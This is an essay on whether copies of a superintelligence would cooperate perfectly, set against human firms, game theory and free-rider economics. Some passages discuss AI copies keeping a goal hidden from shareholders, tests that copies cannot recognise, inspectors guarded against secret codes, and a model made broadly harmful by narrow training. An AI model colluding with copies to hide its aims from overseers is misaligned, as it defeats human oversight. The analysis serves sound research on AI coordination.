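# Would a superintelligence cooperate perfectly with copies of itself? A comparison with human organisations

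## The claim, and what counts as a copy and as cooperation

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that would far outperform the best human minds in practically every field. It would probably be software, so many copies of it could run at once, given enough computers. Some writers on advanced AI expect these copies to work together without the conflicts of interest, mistrust and bargaining that slow companies and governments. If they are right, a group of copies could carry out plans that a human organisation of the same size could not.

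Whether they are right depends on what the copies want and what each one knows. Copying can remove conflicts of interest if the copies have a shared goal, which here means a goal about the state of the world, such as curing a disease, that is met no matter which copy achieves it. Not every copied goal is shared in this sense, because two copies that each want "that I succeed" can want incompatible things. Copying alone also does not remove coordination failures, which are bad joint results that occur even though the agents want the same outcome or would all prefer another achievable one. Copies with a single goal can still choose plans that clash, act on different information, or all make the same mistake.

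A recent version of the claim appears in *The Artificial Self*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety. It gives several reasons to expect AI systems to be "unusually good at coordination across instances", where an instance is one running copy. A reader replied that this holds mainly for designed groups, such as coding agents built to work on the same task. That seems a fair caution, because a designer who gives every copy the same task has already removed most of the conflict, and the cooperation that results from this should not be attributed to copying.

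### One system or many

The definition of superintelligence above follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields it covers. This breadth rules out the chess computer Deep Blue, which is good at only one thing. Bostrom also excludes corporations and the scientific community. They manage intellectual feats that no individual could, but he considers them too loosely integrated to count as intellects, and they do much worse than single humans at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

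Bostrom leaves open how a superintelligence would be built, and mentions both a single computer and an ensemble of networked computers. Whether a system is one mind or many therefore depends on how integrated it is, not on how many machines it runs on. In a fully integrated system, all decisions draw on one store of information and serve one plan, so the question of cooperation hardly arises. Copies running at the same time are separate decision-makers, and each learns what the others know only if information passes between them. Bostrom expects copies to be plentiful, since an extra one costs almost nothing beyond the hardware, but he adds that it might be more efficient to put all the computing power into a single super-intellect, which would leave no copies to cooperate.

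His 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster, and a quality superintelligence performs intellectual tasks that humans cannot manage in practice. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. The book's definition, as given in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Collective superintelligence*, requires the group's overall performance to vastly outstrip that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. The members need not be superintelligent themselves. The question here is mainly about copies that are individually superintelligent, though much of the reasoning also applies to lesser copies that are superintelligent only as a group.

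Unlike faster or better single minds, collectives gain only on tasks that can be split into parts, and they have to spend effort on communication between the parts. The notes in *Superintelligence 5* give the example of a person running at ten times normal speed, who would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. But the summary also lists well-aligned goals, which duplication could produce, among the advantages of digital minds. The claim about copies starts from this idea.

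### What it means to copy a language model

The AI systems that people copy on a large scale today are language models. A language model is a program that takes text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Training sets the program's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any text. These numbers stay fixed in ordinary use, and a company can run the same parameters in a very large number of conversations at once.

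Conversations with the same model differ in their context, the text that the model processes. The context usually includes a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model), the user's requests, and any notes or documents that the surrounding software supplies. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains that the model stores intermediate results for every token and retrieves the relevant ones when it processes later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a modest, openly available model from Meta, processing the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. Two conversations with the same model therefore share parameters but have very different working states, and the parameters do not carry those states from one conversation to the other.

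Even two copies with identical contexts can diverge, because the model outputs probabilities for the next token and the software draws one at random according to them. If one copy writes "yes" where the other writes "perhaps", each then continues from a different text.

"Copying an AI" can mean several things. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a study of legal liability for AI agents, lists three: copying the weights alone, the weights together with the system prompt, or the entire conversation so far. A copy of the weights alone has the original's general abilities and tendencies but knows nothing of its current work. A copy of the whole conversation matches the original up to the moment of copying, after which the two receive different messages and results. In this report, "divergence" means the growth of differences after copying, whether through information, instructions,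 memory or further training.

We cannot count copies by looking at the hardware. One processor can serve many conversations at once, and successive steps of one conversation can run in New York, Texas and California, an example that Beckmann and Butlin take from the philosopher David Chalmers. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation, not to the abstract model or the machine. Beckmann and Butlin defend a closely related view, on which the entity ends if the software switches to another model partway through the conversation. Opinion remains unsettled, and *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports six coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI "self": around the weights, the single instance, the collective of instances, the lineage of successive models, the character, or the whole system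 with its tools and surroundings.

This report uses three terms consistently. A copy is an AI that starts with the same program and learned parameters as another, whatever happens to it later. An agent is one running copy with its own task, memory and tools. A swarm is a group of many AI agents that work at the same time and can affect or message one another. The report's argument does not depend on which of these is the true self.

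Arbel and colleagues would count agents by their goals instead. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom the authorities cannot tell apart. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's misdeeds will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If both are happy so long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, so the law has to treat them as one. This approach makes sense for assigning liability, but here it would settle too much by definition, since copies with conflicting aims would never count as one agent failing to cooperate with itself. This report therefore counts each running copy as an agent, whatever it wants, and leaves open how well the copies work together.

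### Perfect cooperation and three ways to miss it

A group cooperates perfectly when it reaches the result that one decision-maker with everyone's information and no delay would reach. A group whose members are all friendly, honest and hard-working can still fall short of this standard because two of them did the same job or a message arrived a second late.

The standard is clearest where all the agents want the same thing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that there is then a well-defined optimum, and measures miscoordination by how far the agents fall short of it. Where the agents want different things, the imagined decision-maker would have to weigh one agent's aims against another's, and there may be no agreed way to do so. A weaker test is whether some other outcome would be better for at least one agent and worse for none. If there is one,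 the group has wasted something. Economists call the outcomes that cannot be improved in this way the Pareto frontier, and the paper uses "conflict" for any result off that frontier among agents with differing aims.

One reason cooperation fails is that agents have conflicting aims, meaning that they rank the possible outcomes differently. Such conflicts are easy to overlook between agents that resemble each other. Hammond and colleagues point out that two agents who each want a prize that only one can win have symmetric but not identical preferences. Their preferences are identical only if they win or lose as a team. Human teammates rarely have identical preferences, since each may also care who scores the winning goal. Developers can more easily give AI agents exactly the same objective, which is the strongest reason to expect copies to cooperate better than people.

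Agents whose aims don't conflict can still get a bad result if each sees only part of the situation and the right joint action depends on all of it. Copies start with the same background knowledge, but once they begin different tasks, each learns things the others don't know, so even a perfectly loyal copy can do the wrong thing.

The remaining cause is shared error. Hammond and colleagues warn that agents built on the same underlying model may share its biases, security vulnerabilities and ways of failing. If a hundred copies check a proof and all have the same blind spot, their unanimous approval is little better evidence than one copy's approval. The definition of perfect cooperation has to assume a decision-maker who reasons correctly from the pooled information; otherwise a group that was unanimously wrong would count as cooperating perfectly. Copying probably makes this problem worse,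 because the members of a human organisation have different educations and habits of mind.

Miscoordination and conflict call for different remedies. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI agents, argues that technical measures such as shared protocols and better error handling can reduce miscoordination, but that conflict comes from the agents' incentives and will persist if harmful actions serve those incentives. Hammond and colleagues similarly expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, but greater capability may make the outcome worse where aims conflict. Intelligence alone therefore supports the claim about copies of a superintelligence only to the extent that their aims already agree.

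### The prisoner's dilemma, and a game without a conflict

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of conflicting aims. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation around 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with a version in which a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on minor firearms charges.

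Staying silent counts as cooperation because it helps the partner, and confessing counts as defection. In the table, higher numbers are better, and the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives the row player more in both cases, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperating. The column player faces the same numbers, so two players who reason this way both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both cooperating.

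Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player could do better by changing their own move alone. A player who switches from mutual defection to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can rise from 3 to 5 by defecting. An outcome where only one side defects is not an equilibrium either, because the exploited player can rise from 0 to 1 by defecting too.

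A single decision-maker who chose both moves and valued the two players equally would pick mutual cooperation, which yields a total of 6, compared with 5 for one-sided defection and 2 for mutual defection. The players lose the difference between 6 and 2 by deciding separately. Taking turns exploiting each other would also yield less than mutual cooperation, averaging 2.5 per player per round instead of 3.

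The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that players who rationally pursue goals of any kind, not only selfish ones, can fall into the same trap if their goals rank the outcomes in this pattern. Two charities competing for the same donors could fall into it, and so could two copies of one AI if each wants its own project to succeed.

Two drivers approaching each other must each choose a side of the road. They are safe if both keep left or both keep right, and they crash if they choose differently. They rank the outcomes identically, and neither can gain by cheating. But neither choice dominates, because the best one depends on what the other driver does. There are two equilibria, and the payoffs don't favour either.

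Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment on such a case with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They trained one version further on American rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules that had them pull to the left. Together, the two versions failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes. Without the extra training, they failed in 2 of 40. The model is old and the experimenters built the clash in on purpose, so the results are weak evidence about stronger systems. But they illustrate how divergence after copying can prevent coordination between agents whose interests don't conflict.

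Talking would have helped those drivers. When agents have identical preferences, one can announce what it will do and the others can plan around it, because the announcer has no reason to lie. An announcement helps much less in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who promises to cooperate still does better by defecting, and the other player knows it.

The evidence on whether copies would avoid both kinds of trouble comes from philosophical argument, research on human organisations, decision theory and game theory, experiments with copies of language models, and reports of large groups of AI agents at work. No superintelligence exists to observe. The arguments and theorems apply to one only if it would meet their assumptions. The other evidence is about people or present AI systems, which may differ from a superintelligence in the respects that matter.

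## The argument that copies would work as one agent

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the term "goal coordination" for the advantage that digital minds could gain from having the same goals. Large human organisations lose effort because their members rarely all want the same thing. Bostrom expects a "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, to avoid this loss. He lists shared memory as a separate advantage. According to *Superintelligence 5*, it may be available only to some forms of AI.

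Bostrom makes the point briefly, and other writers have worked out the details, some for emulated human minds and some for AI. Their combined argument has four premises.

| Premise | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Copies of one mind start with the same goal. | Aims |
| It is a shared goal, so no copy minds which of them achieves it. | Aims |
| The copies keep this goal while they work. | Aims |
| Each copy can get whatever the others have learned that bears on its own choices. | Information |

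The conclusion is that the copies would act much as a single agent with all their information would. Most of the writing is about the premises on aims, which would rule out conflicts of interest. Even if all four premises hold, the copies, like the two drivers, still need a way to settle on one of several equally good plans. Writers who make the argument mostly assume that the copies would have one.

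### Workers with tested loyalties

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes in detail how a group of copies could acquire and keep common aims. The copies are whole brain emulations, hypothetical programs that would mimic individual human brains closely enough to do those people's work. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's aims.

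Every copy of a saved emulation starts with the same motives and loyalties, so examining one copy tells testers about all the others. Shulman suggests exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the running software. No employer could examine a job applicant this thoroughly. The testers could also start each test from the same saved state, so that a copy would not remember earlier tests and could not learn to recognise them.

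Testing establishes only what the copies want at the start, and their values may diverge as they have different experiences. Shulman proposes that each copy consent to deletion after a short period of work and be replaced by a fresh copy of the saved state. An owner could then staff an army, a bureaucracy or a police force with billions of copies whose motives have little time to change. Shulman expects such copies to solve collective action problems (cases where everyone gains if all contribute, but each would rather leave it to the others) even where no law makes them cooperate.

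Deleting a copy, however, removes what it learned along with any change in its values. Shulman allows for new "snapshots" once a copy has learned what a long job requires, but a snapshot also preserves any other effects of that experience, so a cautious owner would have to test it again. Frequent restoration therefore keeps aims stable but loses information, unless the copies leave good records for their successors.

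An emulated human might also refuse to be deleted, but Shulman gives two reasons why some would agree. The first is that many people who have thought about personal identity believe psychological continuity is what matters in survival, and a recent copy would supply it. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Shulman points out that the question covered only later versions of a person, not "copy-siblings", who exist at the same time and descend from a common original. Cooperation between copies mostly involves siblings, so the survey is only indirect support. The second reason is devotion to a cause. A soldier willing to die once for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million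 times if other copies carried on her projects.

The last part of Shulman's argument is that competition would make such groups more common, because willingness to be deleted would make emulations more productive. Their owner could save an emulation when it was rested and alert, start a copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. An owner could also test different kinds of education on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best performers as templates for the next generation, and delete the rest.

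In an unregulated market, people would keep copying emulations until an emulation's wages barely covered the rent on its hardware. Even a modest productivity advantage would then let one lineage outbid the others for hardware, and emulations that cared mainly about themselves could not afford to keep running. Shulman concludes that superorganisms could come to make up most of the emulated population. A government could forbid this at home, but it would risk falling behind countries that didn't.

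Shulman illustrates the difference in motives with a military example in which each of two powers could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own inhabitants. Individuals who value their own lives would each face a 90% chance of death, whereas members of a superorganism would regard the same loss as routine turnover because new hardware could soon run replacements. The selection argument seems plausible under the conditions Shulman assumes, but those include cheap emulations, nearly perfect competition and weak regulation.

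Common descent also doesn't help superorganisms with different ancestors cooperate. Shulman proposes that they sign treaties enforced by joint inspection teams, with copies from each side. The inspectors' messages would be short and public to prevent the use of secret codes, and the inspectors would be regularly restored to saved states so that they could not carry away military secrets. Most of these measures resemble those used between human states that distrust each other.

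### Minds built without self-interest

An AI need not share humans' attachment to their own lives. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, discusses this possibility under the heading "Perfect Co-operation". The discussion starts from economist Mancur Olson's work on public goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they helped pay for them. In a large group, one member's contribution makes almost no difference, so a selfish member does best by leaving the work to others. If enough members reason this way, the group goes without something they all want. For instance, small companies may leave a large one to lobby for a law that would help the whole industry, and the industry then spends too little on lobbying.

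Sotala traces this problem to self-interest, which evolution favours because it helps organisms to survive and breed. Designed minds might lack it. They could share one goal system and cooperate without losses from defection or devoting resources to enforcement. Sotala acknowledges that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to preserve itself, since it can pursue the goal only while it exists. But this reason is much weaker for a copy, because losing one copy would not seriously threaten a goal that many others also pursue.

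If the designers succeed, the copies will almost by definition have no conflicts of interest. But Sotala says that perfect cooperation depends to some degree on digital minds being easy to understand and modify, and leaves open whether they will be. A developer who could not tell what goal a system had, or could not change it, might unknowingly copy a self-centred goal.

Sotala also argues that copies would communicate more easily than people do. People misunderstand each other partly because they attach different concepts to the same words, and copies would have very similar concepts. Digital minds might also exchange far more information per second than speech allows, or pass on a skill as a self-contained module. *AGIs as collectives*, an online post about groups of advanced AI systems, predicts strong incentives to make many copies of one system and says that putting the copies in contact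 to share new knowledge would make them more efficient. Even if sharing is easier for copies, someone still has to connect them after making them, and each copy has to work out which of its discoveries the others need.

### Firms staffed by copies

The argument has a commercial version that does not require anyone to specify an AI's goals in full. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) asks why companies stop growing. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a human can.) Large companies have advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more output, but the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, and beyond some size it cancels the gains.

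Dai then imagines a company in which every worker is an AI that tries to do what the chief executive wants. Such a company would avoid almost all the internal costs of differing values. It would need little auditing or monitoring, and it would have no agency costs, which are the losses when people hired to act for others pursue their own ends. Companies could therefore grow much larger. On efficiency grounds alone, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy. He suggests that some countries might nationalise their productive resources and put them under one AGI to outcompete the rest.

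Dai had earlier suggested that different AIs might coordinate by merging their goals. Copies that all defer to one executive don't need to merge their goals or have them written down as a formula. Deference also makes it easier to satisfy the premise that the copies share a goal, because what the executive wants is the same for every copy. The premise would still fail if each copy wanted to be the one who pleased the executive, as ambitious employees often do.

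The savings Dai describes come from removing differences in values, which would prevent some losses from unequal information. In a used-car sale, for example, the seller knows the car's faults and has a reason to hide them, so the buyer may refuse a deal that would have been good for both. Copies with a shared goal would have no reason to deceive one another, so this kind of loss would disappear. But an honest copy in one factory may not know that a copy in another factory needs a part. How much a company would save by staffing itself with copies therefore depends on how much of its present cost comes from conflicting aims rather than from knowledge that is hard to gather in one place.

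A more recent essay, *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), tries to answer this. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote it, and developed it with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Patel imagines Google run by AI copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies replace the company's 30,000 middle managers, set the strategy for every product and review every change to the software. Patel expects every manager to work only toward the company's results and to have Pichai's good judgment. The company could also copy whole teams that have worked well together.

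The essay adds to the older versions a way to bring information back to the centre. A much larger AI, "mega-Sundar", would learn from everything the copies saw. The copies might send it summaries, pass it the internal numerical representations they compute with, or let it build their discoveries into its own parameters. It would constantly send out specialised copies and reabsorb what they learned. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication" in such a company.

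This account is one of the fullest statements of the argument because it covers both aims and information, but Patel gives only a 25% chance that it roughly describes how firms of such AIs would work. The proposed channels would have to carry the experience of perhaps millions of copies, and Patel does not estimate how much of it the centre could use in time. A footnote suggests that it may be better for copies to keep communicating in discrete symbols, as language does, because a narrow channel forces the sender to compress information into something useful.

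Patel also does not predict that one company will take over everything. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's theory that firms exist because organising work internally is often cheaper than arranging every task through the market. If AI makes internal organisation much cheaper, firms should grow. But a firm's internal plans need some outside test, such as profit and loss, and a very large firm could lose touch with what its customers want even if its copies all agreed with one another.

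He expects one conflict, between shareholders and workers, to get worse, because the AI workers would know everything about the company while the shareholders would know as little as they do now. Perfect cooperation among the copies would not help the shareholders if the copies' common goal differed from theirs, and it might make the difference harder to detect, since no dissenting employee would report it. Shulman's tests face the same difficulty, because any hidden motive they miss in the original would be in every copy.

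The economists Hadfield and Koh (2025) are more cautious, but they agree in *An Economy of AI Agents* that the obstacles that keep human firms from growing without limit seem "intrinsic to humans but not to AI". People can pass on only some of what they know, and most dislike work. AI agents could exchange information almost instantly, and if designers could reward them in a way that prevented shirking, nobody would need to monitor them.

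But Hadfield and Koh also explain why designers may fail. Training produces AI systems whose goals are hard to read, and developers cannot specify every desired behaviour in advance, just as employers cannot write complete contracts. Some researchers doubt that current language models have stable preferences at all. Hadfield and Koh also describe an experiment in which developers trained a model to put security flaws into software. The model later advised a user with marital troubles to try hiring an assassin, though it had not given such advice before the training.

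If training for a narrow task can change a model's behaviour so broadly, a company that trains Patel's specialised copies for different jobs may give them different aims without intending to. The experiment is weak evidence about a superintelligence, which might be much better at checking what training had done to its copies. But it is a reason to doubt that specialised copies of an AI would keep the same goal just because they had the same origin.

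### Objections and replies

Of the argument's premises, ordinary work casts most doubt on the one that copies keep the same aims. A copy that has spent a year negotiating with suppliers is no longer identical to one that has spent the year designing engines. If each cares about the other because they are alike, their loyalty may weaken as they become less similar. Someone could reasonably decide to help her copies without reserve today and treat them as strangers once they had changed enough.

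Shulman proposes restoring copies before they change much. Another option, which no human employer has, is to install the same update in every copy at once. Both measures work only if the copies accept them and someone decides which version is the right one. The copies will agree on this at first, but may not after they diverge. A shared goal is a safer basis for cooperation than affection for similar minds, because it can survive large differences in memory and skill. If one copy becomes an engine designer and another a negotiator, but both want only to cure a disease, they have no reason to fight over how they have changed.

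Emulated people might see their copies as rivals from the first day. Sotala concedes that uploads, which are emulations of particular people, may cooperate no better than humans do now. Copying could then be a disadvantage for them, because more copies competing for the same jobs would drive down wages for all of them. For example, a thousand copies of a woman who wants her old house and job back would all want the same house and job.

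Shulman has a reply even for people who care only about their own future selves. Suppose A is about to be copied and will become both B and C. If A cares equally about both, she would want them to care equally about each other, so she has a reason to train that attitude into herself beforehand. This seems right, but A has that reason only before the copying, and once B exists, she has no such reason unless the training worked. Owners could also choose originals who were already willing to sacrifice themselves, which is a reason to expect the emulations that people actually copy to cooperate more than copies of a random person would.

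It is less clear how far this objection applies to AI. Sotala's designed minds would have no self-interest to overcome. But present language models learn from human writing, and Hadfield and Koh note that the models' departures from textbook rationality may resemble human biases. The models might also pick up some human rivalry from that writing, though their training does not guarantee this and it would need to be tested.

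Deleting and replacing copies is also open to a moral objection. In a later paper, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that economic pressure could lead to the constant erasure of "obsolete" minds and their replacement by more productive ones. Enormous numbers of minds could die young, and if they matter morally, they might have an especially strong claim to resources that would let them live longer. A society that accepted this claim might forbid rapid deletion, and Shulman's superorganisms would then lose their main protection against drift. The objection would be weaker if replacing a mind with an exact copy continued the same person, but Shulman and Bostrom regard that question as unsettled.

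A sceptic might also point out that companies and governments already combine many intelligent agents and have never worked as one mind. Sotala mentions a related view, that organisations are already intelligent agents more powerful than individuals and that AI would only gradually add to their power. He replies that organisations cannot redesign their members, lose efficiency as they grow, and can be captured by small interest groups within them. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* likewise calls human groups a limited analogy, since nobody can separate a person's mind into modules or move it to another body, and AIs may work very differently from human brains. These replies show that the failures of human organisations don't prove that copies would fail too.

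Copies might also lack an advantage of human groups, which often do better than individuals because their members differ. AI Impacts describes a 1932 experiment by Shaw in which four-person groups solved reasoning problems far more often than people working alone. Nobody solved the last two problems, but when groups discussed them, most of the rejected suggestions were wrong, and the person who rejected a suggestion was usually not the one who had made it. Similarly, the average of many people's estimates tends to be accurate because their random errors cancel out. Copies with a shared blind spot would lose both benefits. A company could train some copies differently so that they caught more of one another's errors, but it would then have to make sure that the training had not also changed their goals.

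## What human organisations lose to conflicting aims and to poor information

Dai predicts that companies staffed by copies would outgrow human companies. That prediction depends on how much human companies lose to conflicting aims and how much they lose to scattered knowledge. Economists and psychologists have studied both problems in people, and a few experiments measure them separately.

Conflicting aims and poor information often occur together. The economist Bengt Holmström met both in his first job, which he describes in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016). Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories, hired him to run a planning model with thousands of variables to help top management decide where to invest. He had to collect the data from factory staff, who distrusted him and wanted to know which numbers would win their own plant its share of the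 money. But Holmström concluded that good data would have been very hard to get even if the staff had had the best intentions. The quality of the data varied a lot, and staff at factories that depended on each other often disagreed about the figures. If everyone had wanted only what was best for Ahlstrom, nobody would have shaded the numbers, but many of the numbers would still have been wrong.

### Why firms exist and what limits them

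In a market, prices direct resources without anyone in charge, while inside a company managers direct them. The Economist's *Coase's theory of the firm* (2017) gives the example of an employee who moves to another division because a manager orders it, not because the wages there are higher. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why managers direct some activities if prices can do so.

His answer was that using a market has costs. A later essay on his paper, also called *The Nature of the Firm*, mentions the costs of finding out the relevant prices and of negotiating contracts that cover every contingency and leave no room for opportunism. Guarding against opportunism is a cost of conflicting aims, which copies with a shared goal could avoid. They would still have to find out where a machine part would be most useful, which is a problem of information.

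Coase also asked why one company doesn't produce everything. He thought that as a company grows, each further task may cost more to organise, and managers may make more mistakes about where to use resources. The company stops growing when it could have the next task done just as cheaply through the market. Both problems come from how much managers can know and attend to, so they can arise even when everyone is loyal, and a shared goal alone would not remove them. A superintelligence might be able to organise much more before these problems stopped it, but because it was more capable, not because it consisted of copies.

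Conflicting aims matter more in a later theory by the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz (1972). It starts from team production, in which several people's work goes into one product and an observer cannot easily tell who contributed what. If two men load crates into a truck together, the number of crates does not show how hard each lifted. According to Wikisum's summary of their paper, *Production, information costs, and economic organization*, firms arise in this theory because information about the members' work is costly, whereas in Coase's they arise because constant negotiation is costly.

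Alchian and Demsetz concluded that a team needs a monitor, who should keep whatever is left after everyone else is paid and so have a reason to watch carefully. *Monitoring in Teams* (Grosse, Putterman and Rockenbach, 2008), a laboratory study of the theory, models monitoring as a change in each member's incentives, so that members who would otherwise gain by leaving the work to others gain by working hard.

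A team may hire its own monitor. *Cheung on Alchian and Demsetz* (2015) repeats an anecdote about men who hauled boats up a fast stretch of the Yangtze while an overseer whipped them. When an American passenger protested, the captain explained that the men owned the right to haul boats there and had hired the overseer themselves. Whether or not this happened, the arrangement makes economic sense, because each man would like to pull less hard while the others do the work, and all of them may gain if someone stops everyone from doing so. Copies that cared only about getting the boat upstream would not need whipping, though they might still want someone to call out the rhythm.

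Owners have a similar problem with managers. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) developed the concept of agency costs, which Dai expects copies to avoid. The lecture notes *Back to Jensen and Meckling* divide these costs into monitoring, bonding and residual loss. Monitoring costs are what the owner spends to watch the manager, for instance by hiring auditors. Bonding costs are what the manager spends to reassure the owner, for instance by accepting limits on her freedom to act. Residual loss is the harm that remains because her decisions still differ from those best for the owner.

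Suppose a woman owns all of a company and considers spending 100 units of its money on a luxurious office. She bears the whole cost, so she buys the office only if it is worth at least 100 to her. If she sells 70% of the shares and stays on as manager, the office costs her 30. She will now buy it even if it is worth 40 to her, and the new shareholders will lose 70. Buyers who foresee this will pay less for the shares, so she has her own reason to accept an audit.

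### Ten partners who share what they produce

Holmström formalised the free-rider problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). In the model, as described in Border's lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), each team member chooses how hard to work. Nobody can observe anyone else's effort, only the team's total output, and each member cares only about their own effort and pay. The loss can be large, as a simple case shows.

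Suppose ten partners divide their output equally. Output is the sum of their efforts, and an effort of e costs the partner who makes it e²/2, measured in units of output. Each extra unit of effort adds one unit of output, of which that partner receives a tenth. The marginal cost of effort is e (the derivative of e²/2), so each partner stops at e = 0.1, where the marginal cost equals her share of the extra output. Together they produce 10 × 0.1 = 1 at a total cost of 10 × 0.1²/2 = 0.05, which leaves a surplus of 0.95.

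The partners' joint surplus would be largest if each worked until a further unit of effort cost as much as it produced, which happens at an effort of 1. Output would then be 10, the efforts would cost 10 × 1²/2 = 5, and the surplus would be 5. When each partner looks after herself, they get only 19% of that surplus. No partner can fix this alone. If one of them raises her effort from 0.1 to 1, output rises by 0.9. She receives 0.09 of this and bears 0.495 in extra cost, so she loses 0.405, while the other nine gain 0.81 between them.

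The same calculation for other team sizes gives these results:

| Partners | Effort of each | Surplus they get | Surplus available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 50 |

However many partners join, their surplus never reaches 1.

These partners are already identical in their abilities, their information and the kind of preference they have, since each wants more pay and less work for herself. Ten copies of an AI with this self-centred goal would also end up with 0.95. If every partner instead cared about the total surplus, no matter who received it, each would count everything she adds to output and choose an effort of 1. They would not need a monitor. They would not need to talk either, because in this example the best effort for one partner does not depend on what the others do. The calculation holds for any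 agents that fit its assumptions, including a superintelligence, but few real tasks are this simple.

Partners who cannot change their aims can change their contract, but no way of dividing the output will make the efficient efforts stable as long as they always divide all of it among themselves. Each partner would have to receive the full value of the last unit she added, and they cannot pay out one unit ten times. Holmström proposed bringing in an outsider. Suppose that each partner receives 1 if total output reaches 10, and that the outsider keeps everything if it doesn't. If nine partners choose an effort of 1, the tenth gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 by doing the same and at most 0 by doing less. Holmström saw this as a reason why firms with partly separate owners have an advantage over partnerships.

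The new contract also has problems. If all the partners expect the others to do nothing, none will work, because one partner would have to produce 10 alone at a cost of 50. The outsider also profits when the team fails. She could pay one partner slightly more than 0.5 to stay at home, then keep the 9 units the others produced. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, adds that Holmström's solution does not generally work if the members dislike risk. The paper's "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one of the members when output is low, achieves the efficient result under a wider range of conditions than any other contract that divides everything within the team.

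*Incentives, Team Production, Transaction Costs and the Optimal Contract* uses payroll records to estimate the cost of free-riding at a copper mine that paid teams of workers a production bonus. It compares the mine's profit under the bonus system with the profit it could have made with full information. The study attributes two-thirds of the shortfall to incentives and free-riding within teams, and the rest to the use of a simpler bonus contract than the best possible one. Miners who cared only about the total surplus would have avoided both losses, because both come from having to motivate people who bear the effort themselves. But the figures depend on a model of how miners choose their effort, and they exclude losses from the lack of useful information that nobody at the mine had.

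### Reduced effort and poor timing

A group can also produce less than its members would separately because their efforts are poorly coordinated. In the 1880s, the French agricultural engineer Max Ringelmann had people pull on a rope as hard as they could, alone and in groups. *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latané, Williams and Harkins, 1979) reports that a person pulling alone averaged 63 kg, while groups of eight averaged 248 kg, about half of what eight people would have pulled separately. These figures do not show whether the group members tried less hard or pulled at different moments and in different directions.

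Latané and colleagues separated the two causes in an experiment on shouting. Six groups of six male students wore blindfolds and headphones. The headphones played a recording of people shouting, so the students couldn't hear themselves or each other. On some trials a student shouted with one or five others, and on other trials he shouted alone but believed that one or five others were shouting with him. In these "pseudo-groups", nobody else's voice could interfere with his, so any drop in output had to come from reduced effort. The table gives output per person as a percentage of what the students produced when they knew they were alone, and the losses in percentage points.

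| Group size | Real groups | Pseudo-groups | Loss from reduced effort | Remaining loss, from poor coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | 82% | 18 | 16 |
| 6 | 36% | 74% | 26 | 38 |

Latané and colleagues conclude that each cause accounted for about half of the loss, though in the groups of six, poor coordination accounted for a noticeably larger share. The students may have shouted in different directions or been loudest at different moments, and their sound waves may have partly cancelled out.

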